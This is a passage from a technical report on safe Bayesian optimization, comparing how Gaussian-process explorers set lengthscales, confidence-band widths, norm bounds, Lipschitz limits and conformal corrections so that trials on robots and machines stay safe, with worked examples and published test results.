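The proposed hedge is to multiply the standard deviation by a constant large enough that the 95% intervals cover at least 95% of held-out data. If the RBF model's errors on the polynomial system were roughly normal, its intervals would have to be four or five times as wide. This scaling corrects coverage only where the held-out data lie, and the agent may explore elsewhere next.

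### Hedging over a range of lengthscales

Capone and colleagues replace the single best lengthscale with a range. The designer first states a prior distribution over lengthscales, and Bayes' rule updates it using the readings. The method then finds a range, from $\ell'$ to $\ell''$, that holds most of the resulting probability, for example 95%. It centres the confidence band on the mean from any lengthscale $\ell_0$ in the range, usually the best-fitting one, but takes the standard deviation from the shortest. In this report's notation, the bound is

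$$|f(x)-\mu_{\ell_0}(x)| \le \gamma\left(\beta + \frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_{\ell'}(x), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\ell''/\ell'}$$

where $\|y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. If $\beta$ gives a valid band for each fixed lengthscale with probability $1-\rho$, and the range holds a share $1-\delta$ of the probability, the bound is valid everywhere with probability $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)$.

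The inflation factor $\gamma$ makes the band at least as wide as the one from any other lengthscale in the range. Each lengthscale also gives a different mean, and the true lengthscale may not be $\ell_0$, so the term $2\|y\|/\sigma_n$ covers the difference between means.

In the cosine example, a lengthscale range of 1 to 3 gives $\gamma = 1.73$. If the agent uses the mean from the lengthscale of 3 and omits the disagreement term, it certifies settings within about 0.29 of the seed, all of which are safe. With the lengthscale of 3 alone, it would certify settings about five times as far out, to 1.42.

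With the disagreement term included, the full bound certifies nothing at a threshold of 0, not even the seed, however many readings the agent takes. The readings in the example are noise-free, so $\sigma_n$ is zero and the term is infinite. Assuming some noise doesn't help, because a GP with a prior mean of zero can never predict a mean larger than $\sigma(x)\|y\|/\sigma_n$, and the disagreement term alone extends the band at least twice that far on each side.

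Capone and colleagues allow a smaller value if the designer checks how much the means differ. This is easy in the cosine example, where the largest disagreement at a distance of 0.29 is about 0.04, and including it reduces the certified distance only to 0.28. The designer should compute the disagreement rather than ignore it, because it grows with distance from the data, where the guided explorer will tend to go.

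The factor $\gamma$ is also very conservative when there are many inputs, because $\gamma^2$ is the product of the ratios for all of them. A range of 1 to 3 on each of 5 inputs gives a $\gamma$ of about 16, and on 13 inputs about 1,260. For the squared exponential kernel, Capone and colleagues found that $\gamma = 1$ was always enough in their experiments, though they didn't prove that it always is. With $\gamma = 1$ and the disagreement included, the agent in the cosine example certifies settings within 0.47, as it would if it knew that the lengthscale was 1. With this hedge, the agent explores as slowly as the shortest plausible lengthscale requires, even if the function is smoother.

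The designer's prior over lengthscales also needs care. In one experiment, Capone and colleagues used a uniform prior from 0.1 to 100. When there is little data, a range from 5.1 to 100 holds 95% of that prior and leaves out every short lengthscale. A prior uniform in the logarithm of the lengthscale gives short values more weight. Starting the range at the shortest value the designer considers possible is safer still.

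### How well the range worked

In their published experiments, Capone and colleagues tested a simplified version of this hedge. They set $\gamma = 1$, dropped the disagreement term and used bands of $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations on each side. They compared it with a standard GP, which uses the best-fitting settings, and with a fully Bayesian GP, which averages predictions over many plausible settings. If a normal model were correct, about 16% of values would fall outside bands of this width. The table gives the share of test values outside each band.

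| Data set and number of training points | Standard GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Range of lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

The range matched or beat both alternatives on every data set. Averaging over lengthscales helped less, probably because the long lengthscales offset the short ones, which imply more caution. The range still missed 35% of values on the larger Boston set, more than twice the nominal rate and worse than with 50 points. The range narrows as data accumulate, and if the kernel family is wrong, it can narrow around the wrong settings.

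The robot-arm figures seem too bad for lengthscale alone to explain. The formula compares noisy test readings with a band for the noise-free function, so some of the misses may be measurement noise, especially with thousands of training points. All of these were prediction tests on randomly chosen points, so they don't show how often an explorer that chose its own points would have gone wrong.

A second experiment was closer to a safety problem. A controller based on only 10 data points had to make a simulated one-link robot arm follow a target within a set error. Across 100 simulations from random starting positions, the controller that used the range of lengthscales achieved the required accuracy, while the standard and fully Bayesian versions did not. The standard deviation computed with the shortest lengthscale grew faster away from the data, which made the controller correct errors more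 forcefully there.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

The best source for a range of lengthscales is often data from similar machines. Rothfuss and colleagues developed a way to turn such data into a prior for safe exploration. They replay the earlier tasks and check which kernel settings would have given calibrated intervals at every stage.

For each candidate pair of signal variance and lengthscale, the method takes the first reading of a past task, predicts all the later ones and checks how many fall inside the predicted intervals. It repeats this with the first two readings, the first three and so on, for every task and for 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. A pair passes only if the intervals reach their stated coverage in every check, so the hardest past task determines which pairs pass. The method then picks the passing pair with the smallest average standard deviation.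 Because coverage nearly always rises with the variance and falls with the lengthscale, testing one pair rules out many others, and testing 20 pairs was enough to get close to the best one in the robot example.

This gives a plain GP with well-chosen settings. A second stage learns a more detailed prior, in which neural networks supply the mean and kernel. Such learned priors are risky. *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier methods were often "grossly overconfident in their predictions". F-PACOH, the method it proposes, penalizes the learned prior for departing from the plain GP at randomly chosen inputs. The learned prior therefore stays close to the plain one, and keeps its wide intervals, where the earlier tasks provide little data.

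Rothfuss and colleagues tested the combination with SafeOpt and with GoOSE, a related explorer that expands the safe set only where this helps it reach a promising point. Two of the test problems were mathematical functions. The third was a simulated high-precision robot for inspecting silicon wafers, with three controller settings to tune and a limit on vibration. They learned the robot's prior from 20 earlier tasks with 400 readings each, in which the robot made movements of different lengths. On new tasks, the explorers with learned priors found good settings much faster than those with plain GPs, and none of them violated the safety constraint.

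The plain GPs, which used the settings chosen in the first stage, didn't violate it either. In a separate check across many pairs of settings, every pair that passed the coverage test led to runs without violations. The first stage therefore seems to account for much of the safety, and the neural networks mainly for the speed. A designer who cares more about safety than speed could stop after the first stage.

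This approach needs past data. The robot example used 8,000 readings, all from earlier safe exploration with conservative settings. This is realistic, but the past data then contain only safe points. If safety falls more steeply beyond the limit than inside it, the coverage test can't detect this because it has no readings there.

### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Rothfuss and colleagues warn that their method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little past data, or if the past tasks differ systematically from the new one. F-PACOH's penalty protects mainly against the first problem, because the plain GP that the learned prior falls back on also gets its lengthscale from the past tasks. If all the earlier machines had a lengthscale of 3 and the new one has a lengthscale of 1, both priors assume too long a lengthscale, which makes the model overconfident about what is safe.

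Experiments outside safe exploration show that data from earlier tasks can make results worse. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) learned decision policies from recorded data. Adding the data from all earlier tasks made the policy materially worse than using the new task's data alone in 8 to 21 of 30 runs, depending on the sample size. Selecting which tasks to use reduced this to between 0 and 8 runs. These figures measure lost performance, not accident rates. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) optimized the average of the worst outcomes. Models from earlier tasks helped on two problems, but on a third, in which a robot pushed objects, a model fitted from scratch did best.

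One response is to model the old and new tasks jointly with a GP and learn the correlation between them from data. The higher the correlation, the more the old readings narrow the band for the new task, so overestimating it is as dangerous as choosing too long a lengthscale. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) applies the same kind of hedge as Capone and colleagues, finding a set of plausible correlations and widening the band to cover them. The resulting guarantee still assumes that the designer's prior over correlations is right.

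The correlation is also hard to estimate early on, when safety depends on it most. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) shows that rescaling each task's readings by their own average and spread makes the estimated correlation noisier when there are few readings, especially if the old and new readings come from different inputs. The paper's remedies are to estimate each task's average and scale within the model, rule out negative correlations, and measure both tasks at the same inputs. On simple problems, these remedies brought performance back to the level of a model that did not use the old tasks. The failure persisted on harder problems, and the paper does not settle when a system should use no old data.

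A designer can act on the third remedy before exploring. If the old data include readings close to the new machine's seed set, the agent can repeat a few of those measurements and compare the results. If safety changes faster on the new machine, the designer should discard the learned lengthscale and start from a shorter one. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two machines can behave alike near the seed set and differ further out. The distance limit should therefore stay in place for the first trials in either case.

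## Setting the width of the confidence band

A GP with the right kernel and lengthscale can still certify unsafe points as safe if its confidence band is too narrow. Choosing a valid width multiplier β requires a bound on the safety function's RKHS norm, and designers rarely have one. They can guess β, guess the norm, or base safety on a different assumption.

### The valid formula

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a formula that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. After $t$ measurements,

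$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right) - 2\ln\delta}$$

Here $B$ is the upper bound on the norm, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $K_t$ and $I$ are the matrices from the GP formulas, and $\det$ is the determinant. The GP assumes a noise variance of $\lambda$, written $\sigma_n^2$ earlier. The actual noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds $b$ in size satisfies this with $R = b$.

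If the function's norm is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the band contains the function at every point and in every round. (Fiedler and colleagues first print the formula without a square root on the determinant, which makes the band wider than necessary. Their next line has the form above, as does the derivation by Tokmak and colleagues.)

The first term allows for the function's complexity and the second for noise. Suppose the norm bound is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the GP assumes the matching variance of 0.01, the prior variance is 1 and $\delta$ is 1%. After one measurement, β is 13.7. After 20 measurements, it is 14.1 if they are all at the same point and 20.1 if they are far apart, because the determinant grows faster when the measurements are far apart.

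Cutting the failure probability $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises β after the first measurement only from 13.7 to 14.8, whereas doubling the norm bound adds 10. Most of the width therefore comes from the norm bound, which the designer knows least about.

In practice, people have used much smaller constants. Fiedler and colleagues list β = 2 for tuning quadrotor controllers and for the Mars rover simulation described earlier, and values of 3 and 4 in later work. They explain that the older valid formulas often gave bands too wide to use.

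### How often a fixed β fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings from each. They gave the GP the correct kernel and lengthscale, set β to 2 and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band.

On average, the band failed for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions, so β = 2 works well for some functions and very badly for others. The mean and standard deviation imply that the band failed in over 8,000 data sets for at least one function. A designer with one machine has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether β = 2 will work well for it.

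The design of the test probably explains part of the spread. The readings all came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band is ±2 for every data set, so a function that leaves that range there fails every time. A cautious explorer wouldn't rely on the band that far out, so the test may overstate the risk to such an explorer.

The second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. Fiedler and colleagues chose a function with a norm of 10 and set the safety threshold slightly below its average value. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, then ran it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. With β = 2, at least one trial was unsafe in 2,862 runs.

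They then replaced the fixed β with the valid formula, calling this version Real-β-SafeOpt, and set $\delta$ to 1%, which should have limited unsafe trials to no more than about 100 of the 10,000 runs. No runs included an unsafe trial when the algorithm used the true norm of 10, but 1,338 did when it used an assumed norm of 2.5.

That function was the worst of the 100 they tested. The table gives results for all 100, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials per function. Final performance is the value at the point the algorithm judged best, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

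| Setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

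With a norm bound of 2.5, SafeOpt's average violation rate is below the permitted 1%, but its rate on the worst function is 13 times that limit. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so a low average doesn't show that the setting is safe.

The valid formula can also prevent exploration. With the correct norm, nearly a third of runs never started exploring, and with twice that norm, more than two-thirds didn't. Its safety also depends on using the right kernel. With a lengthscale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt again broke the limit far more often than $\delta$ allows.

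### Why engineers can't work out the norm

An engineer may know the range of a quantity, how steeply it can change or roughly where it peaks, but none of these gives an upper bound on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that established engineering knowledge can't currently provide a reliable bound.

We can see why by splitting the function into waves of different frequencies. For many common kernels, the squared norm is a weighted sum of the energy at each frequency, with more weight on higher frequencies. Under the squared exponential kernel, the weight is proportional to $\exp(\ell^2\omega^2/2)$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per unit of input.

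Over a long range of inputs, a ripple whose wavelength equals the lengthscale therefore has about 19,000 times the norm of a very slow wave of the same height. A ripple only 0.001 high contributes as much to the norm as a slow wave 19 high, but the ripple makes almost no difference to safety, and an engineer would probably never notice it.

Changing the kernel family can also greatly change the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norms of several simple functions on the interval $[-1, 1]$. For $\sin(2\pi x)$, the norm is 4.5 under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, which allows functions with kinks, and 21.2 under the smoother Matérn-3/2. For $|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1, the norm is 1.5 under Matérn-1/2 and infinite under Matérn-3/2.

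Readings from the machine give only a lower limit on the norm. In the cosine example with a lengthscale of 3, the exact reading of 1 at the seed gives a limit of 1. After the accident at 1.42, the readings raise the limit to 3.5. For exact readings, the valid β is the norm bound, so the data prove that β = 2 was too small only after the machine has failed.

A very large norm bound isn't practical either. Suppose the agent takes noisy readings at the cosine machine's seed, with the same noise and $\delta$ as before, and every reading happens to be 1. With β = 2, SafeOpt can certify settings up to 0.50 away after one reading. With the valid formula and a norm bound of 10, it needs two readings before the lower edge of the band at the seed rises above the threshold. It needs 30 readings if the bound is 50, and more than 100 if the bound is 100. The number of readings grows roughly with the square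 of the bound, and most of them give the agent no information about other settings.

### Building the safe set without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution takes the GP out of the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies points using the Lipschitz constant $L$ and an upper limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. After reading $y_t$ at the point $x_t$, it adds to the safe set every point $x$ for which

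$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h$$

The proof takes one line. The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the function can fall by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$ on the way to $x$, so

$$f(x) \ge f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h$$

If $L$ and $E$ are valid and the seed set is safe, every trial is safe with certainty. LoSBO still uses a GP to choose which certified point to measure next, but a wrong kernel, lengthscale or β can only waste trials. The designer can change β during the run without affecting safety.

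In the same tests on 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials. It failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs, and its final performance was 90.90%, the best of all the methods. Real-β-SafeOpt reached 82.45% even though it had the correct norm. LoSBO used β = 2, which is too small for a valid band, and Fiedler and colleagues think this optimistic setting helped it explore. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable point, and they suspect it could fail to explore properly on some unusual functions.

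For these results, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. In the cosine example, the true $L$ of 1.57 keeps the first certified set within 0.64 of the seed. An $L$ a third of that size extends the set to 1.91, where the true safety value is −0.99, close to the function's minimum. Making the GP's lengthscale three times too long extended the set only to 1.42. LoSBO therefore does worse here than the GP for an error of the same factor.

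Whether LoSBO is safer in practice therefore depends on whether engineers can bound slopes more reliably than norms. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue that they often can, from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. A slope limit is also easy to interpret and doesn't change with the kernel. But Tokmak and colleagues consider a Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate as a norm.

Fiedler and colleagues also give an example relevant to controller tuning, in which a system multiplies its distance from equilibrium by $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, the distance shrinks almost to nothing over 100,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, it grows about 22,000-fold. Safety can thus be almost constant across the stable settings and drop sharply just beyond them, so a slope measured among safe settings may be far lower than the slope at the boundary. They therefore advise against estimating $L$ during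 exploration, since the agent would already have to be safe to collect the data.

The agent can at least check $L$ against its own readings. If two readings differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points where they were taken, plus $2E$, then $L$ or $E$ is wrong. Combined with the distance limit, this check can catch the error before an accident. With exact readings and a limit of 0.5, the first trial at 0.5 gives 0.71, a drop of 0.29 from the seed. The wrong $L$ allows a drop of only 0.26, so the agent can stop there. The margin is only 0.03, so noise of more than about ±0.015 could hide the error.

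The noise limit $E$ needs similar care, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the designer sets $E$ to 0.3, about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than $E$, and a single such reading can permanently add unsafe points to the set. LoSBO also treats each reading separately, so ten readings of 1 at the seed certify no more than one does, whereas a GP's band narrows with each repeat.

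Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting $E$ to twice the true noise limit. Otherwise, a safe point near the threshold can give a reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. The larger $E$ prevents this but shrinks the certified set.

LoSBO, like SafeOpt, has to divide the space of settings into a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. The variant LoS-GP-UCB needs no grid. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around the measured points, and the variant runs an ordinary optimizer inside each ball. In a test with one input, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

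### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the band but replace the designer's guess at the norm with an estimate, which their algorithm updates before every trial. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random functions that agree with all the readings so far, up to the noise. Each is a weighted sum of several hundred kernel bumps. The readings determine the weights of the bumps at the measured points, and the algorithm draws the other weights and positions at random.
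2. Calculate the norm of each function and sort them by size.
3. Discard a certain number of the largest norms, and take the largest that remains as the bound $B_t$. A neural network's estimate of the norm serves as a minimum.
4. If the previous round's bound was lower, keep that one. (The published pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, but the proofs use the lower value.)

The algorithm then puts $B_t$ into the formula for β. It also uses $B_t$ in place of the Lipschitz constant, since a function's norm limits how much its values can differ between two points. The designer has one fewer number to guess, but if $B_t$ is too low, it both makes the band too narrow and lets the safe set expand too far.

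In their experiments, Tokmak and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that the bound was too low and a 1% chance that the band failed for other reasons. Together these give a guaranteed safety of 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. That guarantee holds with only 99% confidence, because the random draws might be unrepresentative. Fiedler and colleagues aimed for 99% safety in their tests of the valid formula. To reduce the chance of a low bound from 10% to 1%, the algorithm could discard only two or three of the 1,000 norms instead of nearly 80, which would raise the bound and slow exploration.

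The proof that the guarantee covers all rounds also seems to have a gap. Each round's estimate has its own chance of being too low, and the algorithm keeps the lowest estimate. In the proof, this minimum has the same 10% chance of being too low as a single estimate. If the errors were independent, the chance would reach 65% after ten rounds. They are probably far from independent, because every round concerns the same function, but the true chance could still be well above 10%.

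The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function, and that the random functions amount to a prior.

That prior can be calculated from their settings. Over the full range of inputs, a random function has 500 bumps with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so its typical norm before any readings is $\sqrt{500/3}$, or about 13. A true function with a norm of 50 would be far outside the range of the draws. Drawing weights between −4 and 4 would raise the typical norm to about 52. The designer therefore has to guess the number and size of the bumps instead of the norm.

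Readings improve the estimate mainly near where the agent has measured. The agent has no readings beyond the safe region, so the estimate there depends on the random draws. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe areas, so they estimate separate norms for small cubes around the measured points, which lets the agent explore faster where the function is smooth. But if all the readings in a cube are safe, they still provide little information about a sharp drop just beyond them.

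The experiments are still encouraging. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The test was favourable, though, because the functions were also sums of kernel bumps, the readings came from all over the input range, and the true norms were between 1 and 10, below the typical norm of the draws.

A harder test used six simulated control tasks with one to eight inputs to tune. Tokmak and colleagues trained a policy for each task, changed the simulation, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, then let their algorithm adjust the policy. It improved the reward in all six tasks without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit with a low norm bound, crashing the lander, and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a high one. On the two tasks with the most inputs, SafeOpt barely explored even with the low bound, because its grid was too coarse.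 Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm also safely tuned two controller settings on a real inverted pendulum in all 30 trials.

Wenzel and colleagues (who include Tokmak and Fiedler) estimate the norm of the true function without treating that function as a random draw. They fit the smoothest function that passes through a set of exact readings, and repeat this on finer and finer grids. The norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm along a curve whose shape theory predicts, so they can extrapolate to where it levels off. A second method uses the same idea to estimate an upper bound.

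Both methods were very accurate on functions whose norms Wenzel and colleagues could calculate. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the Matérn-3/2 kernel, the true norm and the estimate were both 21.19, and the estimated upper bound was 21.29. Under Matérn-1/2, the upper bound was slightly too low, at 4.49873 instead of 4.49880, so it is not a strict guarantee. In a control example with a simulated chemical reactor, they used an estimated norm to calculate error bounds for a model fitted to 50 readings, and found no violations on a grid of 10,000 points.

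An explorer can't use this method on the machine itself, because the readings have to be noise-free and cover the whole range of inputs, including the unsafe part. The tests used up to 513 readings with one input variable and 6,561 with two. The method is better suited to a simulator, where a crash does no damage. A designer could estimate the norm there, add a margin and use the result on the real machine. The margin has to cover the difference between the simulator and the machine, but doubling the norm bound in Fiedler and colleagues' tests more than doubled the share of runs that never started.

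### When the function is outside the kernel's space

No norm bound is high enough for some functions, including the cosine machine's. On a continuous range of settings, the cosine has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, whatever the lengthscale. The norm is finite on a finite grid, but it keeps rising as the grid gets finer.

One remedy is to split the function into a part that fits the kernel and a small remainder. Suppose $f = g + e$, where $g$ has a norm of at most $B$ and $e$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. Every reading then contains an extra error of up to $\varepsilon$. Together, $t$ such errors can shift the GP's mean by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ standard deviations, and $f$ can differ from $g$ by a further $\varepsilon$. A valid band is therefore

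$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \left(\beta_t + \varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\right)\sigma_t(x) + \varepsilon$$

This deals with the ripple that made the norm so large. If the ripple is 0.001 high and $\lambda$ is 0.01, treating it as part of the remainder adds only 0.04 to β after 20 readings. A remainder of 0.1 adds much more, 4.5 after 20 readings and 10 after 100. With a flexible enough kernel, the designer can make the remainder as small as desired, but usually only by accepting a larger norm for $g$. The designer now has to justify both the norm of $g$ and the size of the remainder.

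*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses a widened band of this kind, but proves a bound on regret, the total amount by which the trials fall short of the best possible result. Some trials can still be disastrous as long as the total stays small, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that the method may try unsafe points. A designer could instead use the lower edge of the widened band to certify points as safe, but would need reliable values for both $B$ and $\varepsilon$.

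### Fixed values that have worked on real robots

Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed values of β have worked on real machines, and cite reports of success with quadrotors and other robots. A small β can be enough because the function's norm is inversely proportional to the prior standard deviation. If a designer chooses a large prior standard deviation, the norm may be 2 or less, and with little noise, β = 2 is then close to the valid value.

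But a few successful runs don't show that this has happened. In the tests above, β = 2 led to a violation in 3.95% of runs on average. If a laboratory's robots behaved like those test functions, a robot would have at least a two-in-three chance of completing ten runs in a row without a violation. Finding a working β by trial and error also means having the failures that a safe explorer is supposed to prevent.

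Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt with a fixed β is cautious but doesn't enforce a hard safety limit. A robot that can fall over a few times without damage may not need a hard limit, so its agent can start with a fixed β and adjust it after violations. A patient or an expensive machine does need one, so the designer should use a slope limit or a norm bound that someone can justify before the first trial. If nobody can justify either, the agent should take only short steps from settings it has already measured as safe.

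## Correcting caution from observed violations

A designer who has no reliable norm bound can also guess β and correct it during the run. Zhang and colleagues' SAFE-BOCP algorithm does this by widening the confidence band after an unsafe trial and narrowing it after a safe one. The designer has to accept some unsafe trials, but the algorithm keeps the violation rate, here the share of trials in a run that are unsafe, below a target the designer sets, whatever the safety function looks like.

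### Learning the width of an interval from past errors

SAFE-BOCP adapts a method called conformal prediction, which puts intervals around any model's predictions. The basic version uses examples that the model wasn't trained on. Suppose we sort the model's errors on 99 such examples by size and take the 90th smallest as the half-width of the next interval. If the next example is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The interval therefore contains the true value with 90% probability, even if the model is poor.

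This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. Guided exploration breaks this condition because the agent chooses each point using earlier results.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the condition by adjusting the intervals online, after each prediction. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept, the method aims the next interval at a miss rate of $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

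$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next interval wider. With $\alpha$ at 10%, one miss has the same effect as nine hits in the other direction.

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method uses an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. So $\alpha_t$ can never drift far, which is only possible if hits and misses occur in about the right proportion. After $T$ predictions, the miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

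$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \eta}{T\eta}$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility. With $\alpha_1$ at 10%, that step size guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 predictions. A step size of 2 gives the same guarantee after 145, but a single miss then changes the interval drastically. A safe explorer may have only 50 trials, so it needs the large step.

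### How SAFE-BOCP sets β

In SAFE-BOCP, an error is an unsafe trial. The algorithm keeps a running excess, $\Delta_t$, which measures how far the number of unsafe trials is ahead of schedule. With noise-free readings, each round works as follows:

1. The agent runs a trial and sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the reading is below the safety threshold, and to 0 otherwise.
2. It updates the excess: $\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - \alpha')$.
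3. It converts the excess into the next width multiplier: $\beta_{t+1} = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\Delta_{t+1}}{2}\right)$, after moving any excess below 0 up to 0 and any above 1 down to 1.
4. It certifies every point where the lower edge of the new band is above the threshold, adds the seed set, and chooses the next trial as SafeOpt does.

An excess of 0.5 gives a β of 0.67, and an excess of 0.95 gives a β of about 2. At an excess of 1 or more, β is infinite, so the agent can only repeat a trial from the seed set. At an excess of 0 or less, β is zero, and the agent certifies any point whose predicted mean is above the threshold.

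The internal target $\alpha'$ is slightly stricter than the designer's target $\alpha$:

$$\alpha' = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right)$$

The proof that this works is short. An unsafe trial can happen only while the excess is below 1, and it adds $\eta(1-\alpha')$. The excess therefore always stays below $1 + \eta(1-\alpha')$. Adding up all the updates shows that the number of unsafe trials in the run is

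$$\alpha' T + \frac{\Delta_{T+1} - \Delta_1}{\eta}$$

Substituting the limit on the excess and the formula for $\alpha'$ gives a number below $\alpha T$. The proof assumes that the seed set is safe and that the agent can always return to it. It assumes nothing about the GP, so a wrong kernel or lengthscale can't invalidate it.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target above zero, but the proof fails if $\alpha'$ is negative. The target must therefore allow more than one unsafe trial over the run. For a run of 50 trials, it must be above 2%.

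### The cosine machine again

To apply the guarantee to the cosine example, where the lengthscale is three times too long, suppose the designer allows a violation rate of 10% over 50 trials, uses a step size of 2 and starts with β = 2.

| Trial | Excess before the trial | β | Setting tried | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.42 | −0.61 |
| 2 to 13 | 2.79, falling to 1.01 | infinite | 0 (the seed) | 1 |
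| 14 | 0.84 | 1.4 | −2 | −1 |
| 15 to 25 | 2.68, falling to 1.06 | infinite | 0 (the seed) | 1 |

SAFE-BOCP doesn't prevent the first accident, and the second is worse. Repeating the seed teaches the agent nothing, and the lengthscale is still 3 when it starts exploring again. The algorithm controls the violation rate mainly by making the agent wait between accidents. With these settings, the earliest that accidents can happen is in trials 1, 14, 26 and 38. (A 10% target permits five unsafe trials out of 50, but the number has to be strictly below $\alpha T$, so the algorithm allows only four.)

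Safe trials make the agent less cautious. Each one lowers the excess by 0.16 here, so if the first six trials had all been safe, β would have dropped from 2 to zero. The agent can then have accidents that a fixed β would have avoided. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for β. This preserves the guarantee, because the proof only requires infinite caution once the excess reaches 1. The limit on each trial's distance from known safe points, described earlier, also preserves the guarantee. Both hedges slow exploration if the model is good.

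### When the readings are noisy

A noisy reading can make an unsafe trial look safe. SAFE-BOCP's second version therefore counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading clears the threshold by a margin. The designer sets the margin so that noise exceeds it with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$ on each of the $T$ trials. The chance that noise makes any unsafe trial count as safe during the run is then at most $\delta$, and the violation rate stays within the target with probability at least $1-\delta$.

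For 25 trials and a $\delta$ of 10%, noise may exceed the margin on only 0.42% of trials. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin has to be 0.26. This causes false alarms, including at the seed. If the seed is truly safe by only 0.2, about 73% of readings there will count as unsafe, and the agent may never leave. (The published proof assumes that a trial from the seed set never counts as an error, which is false with noise. The guarantee still holds, because truly unsafe trials can happen only while the excess is below 1.)

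The designer also needs to know how often large noise occurs. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from samples of the noise, but the estimate needs a safety margin of its own. In the same example, the designer would need about 85,000 samples to be 95% confident in the estimate.

### Tests against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a function of one input, using a GP with the wrong lengthscale. They write the kernel as $\exp(-h\,d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs, so the lengthscale is $\ell = 1/\sqrt{2h}$. The true function had $h = 1/1.62$, and the GP used $h = 1/14.58$:

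$$\ell_{\text{true}} = \sqrt{1.62/2} = 0.9, \qquad \ell_{\text{GP}} = \sqrt{14.58/2} = 2.7$$

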